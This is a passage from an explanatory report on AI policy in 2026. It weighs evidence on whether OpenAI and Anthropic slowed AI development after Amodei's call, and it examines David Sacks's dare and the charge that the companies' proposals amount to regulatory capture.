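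The figures come from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test; OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026); and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute ran its test with the models' safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network.

These results cannot show exactly what happened to the pace after 12 September. The earlier figures date from months before the call, and Astra already existed in August. A large model takes months to train and test, so the effect of a company slowing down in September might not appear until 2027. Nobody can observe how fast the companies would have gone without the call, either.

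Still, they show no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate over a period that included all of its first pause. The pause lasted two weeks, about 15 percent of a quarter, and most research continued, so it should have slowed the company by less than that. Agents that can do more research could easily make up the loss. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November, so its September pause either ended within weeks or did little to delay that model.

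The companies' best models may also be ones they do not sell. On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, a mathematical question that had been open for decades. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for keeping such a model to itself, but its own researchers can still use it.

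Amodei most wanted to limit the growth of AI research done by AI, but OpenAI's own figures suggest that this growth continued at least into October. The call led to outside scrutiny fairly quickly, though on the available evidence it has not yet slowed development.

### Sacks's dare and the charge of regulatory capture

Berkowitz reported that late on 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write or enforce rules in their favor, often to the disadvantage of smaller competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of using his essay to argue for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

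The charge is plausible in one respect. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for auditors and evaluators, and withstand a delay of two or three months, much more easily than a young laboratory can. If the law also made it risky to publish a model's weights, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competition. The proposals also come from the company with the highest revenue in the industry, which makes the charge look stronger.

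Amodei's defenders can point out that he admitted evaluators before a law required it. METR's staff can report failures that Anthropic would rather hide, which would make little sense if the only aim were to burden smaller firms. In his second essay, he also wrote that obeying AI safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for that immunity.

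They have a weaker answer to the dare itself. A company that slows down alone does lose ground, and the law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. But OpenAI's pauses show that a laboratory can stop training for weeks and remain among the leaders. Anthropic could adopt its own proposed wait of 60 to 90 days for one generation of models and publish the dates. It would give something up by doing so, but it would not need anyone else's consent, and rivals who doubted Amodei's sincerity would have better evidence of it than an essay.

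Seventeen days after Sacks demanded that the companies slow down voluntarily, he praised them for signing an accord that set no limit on their speed.
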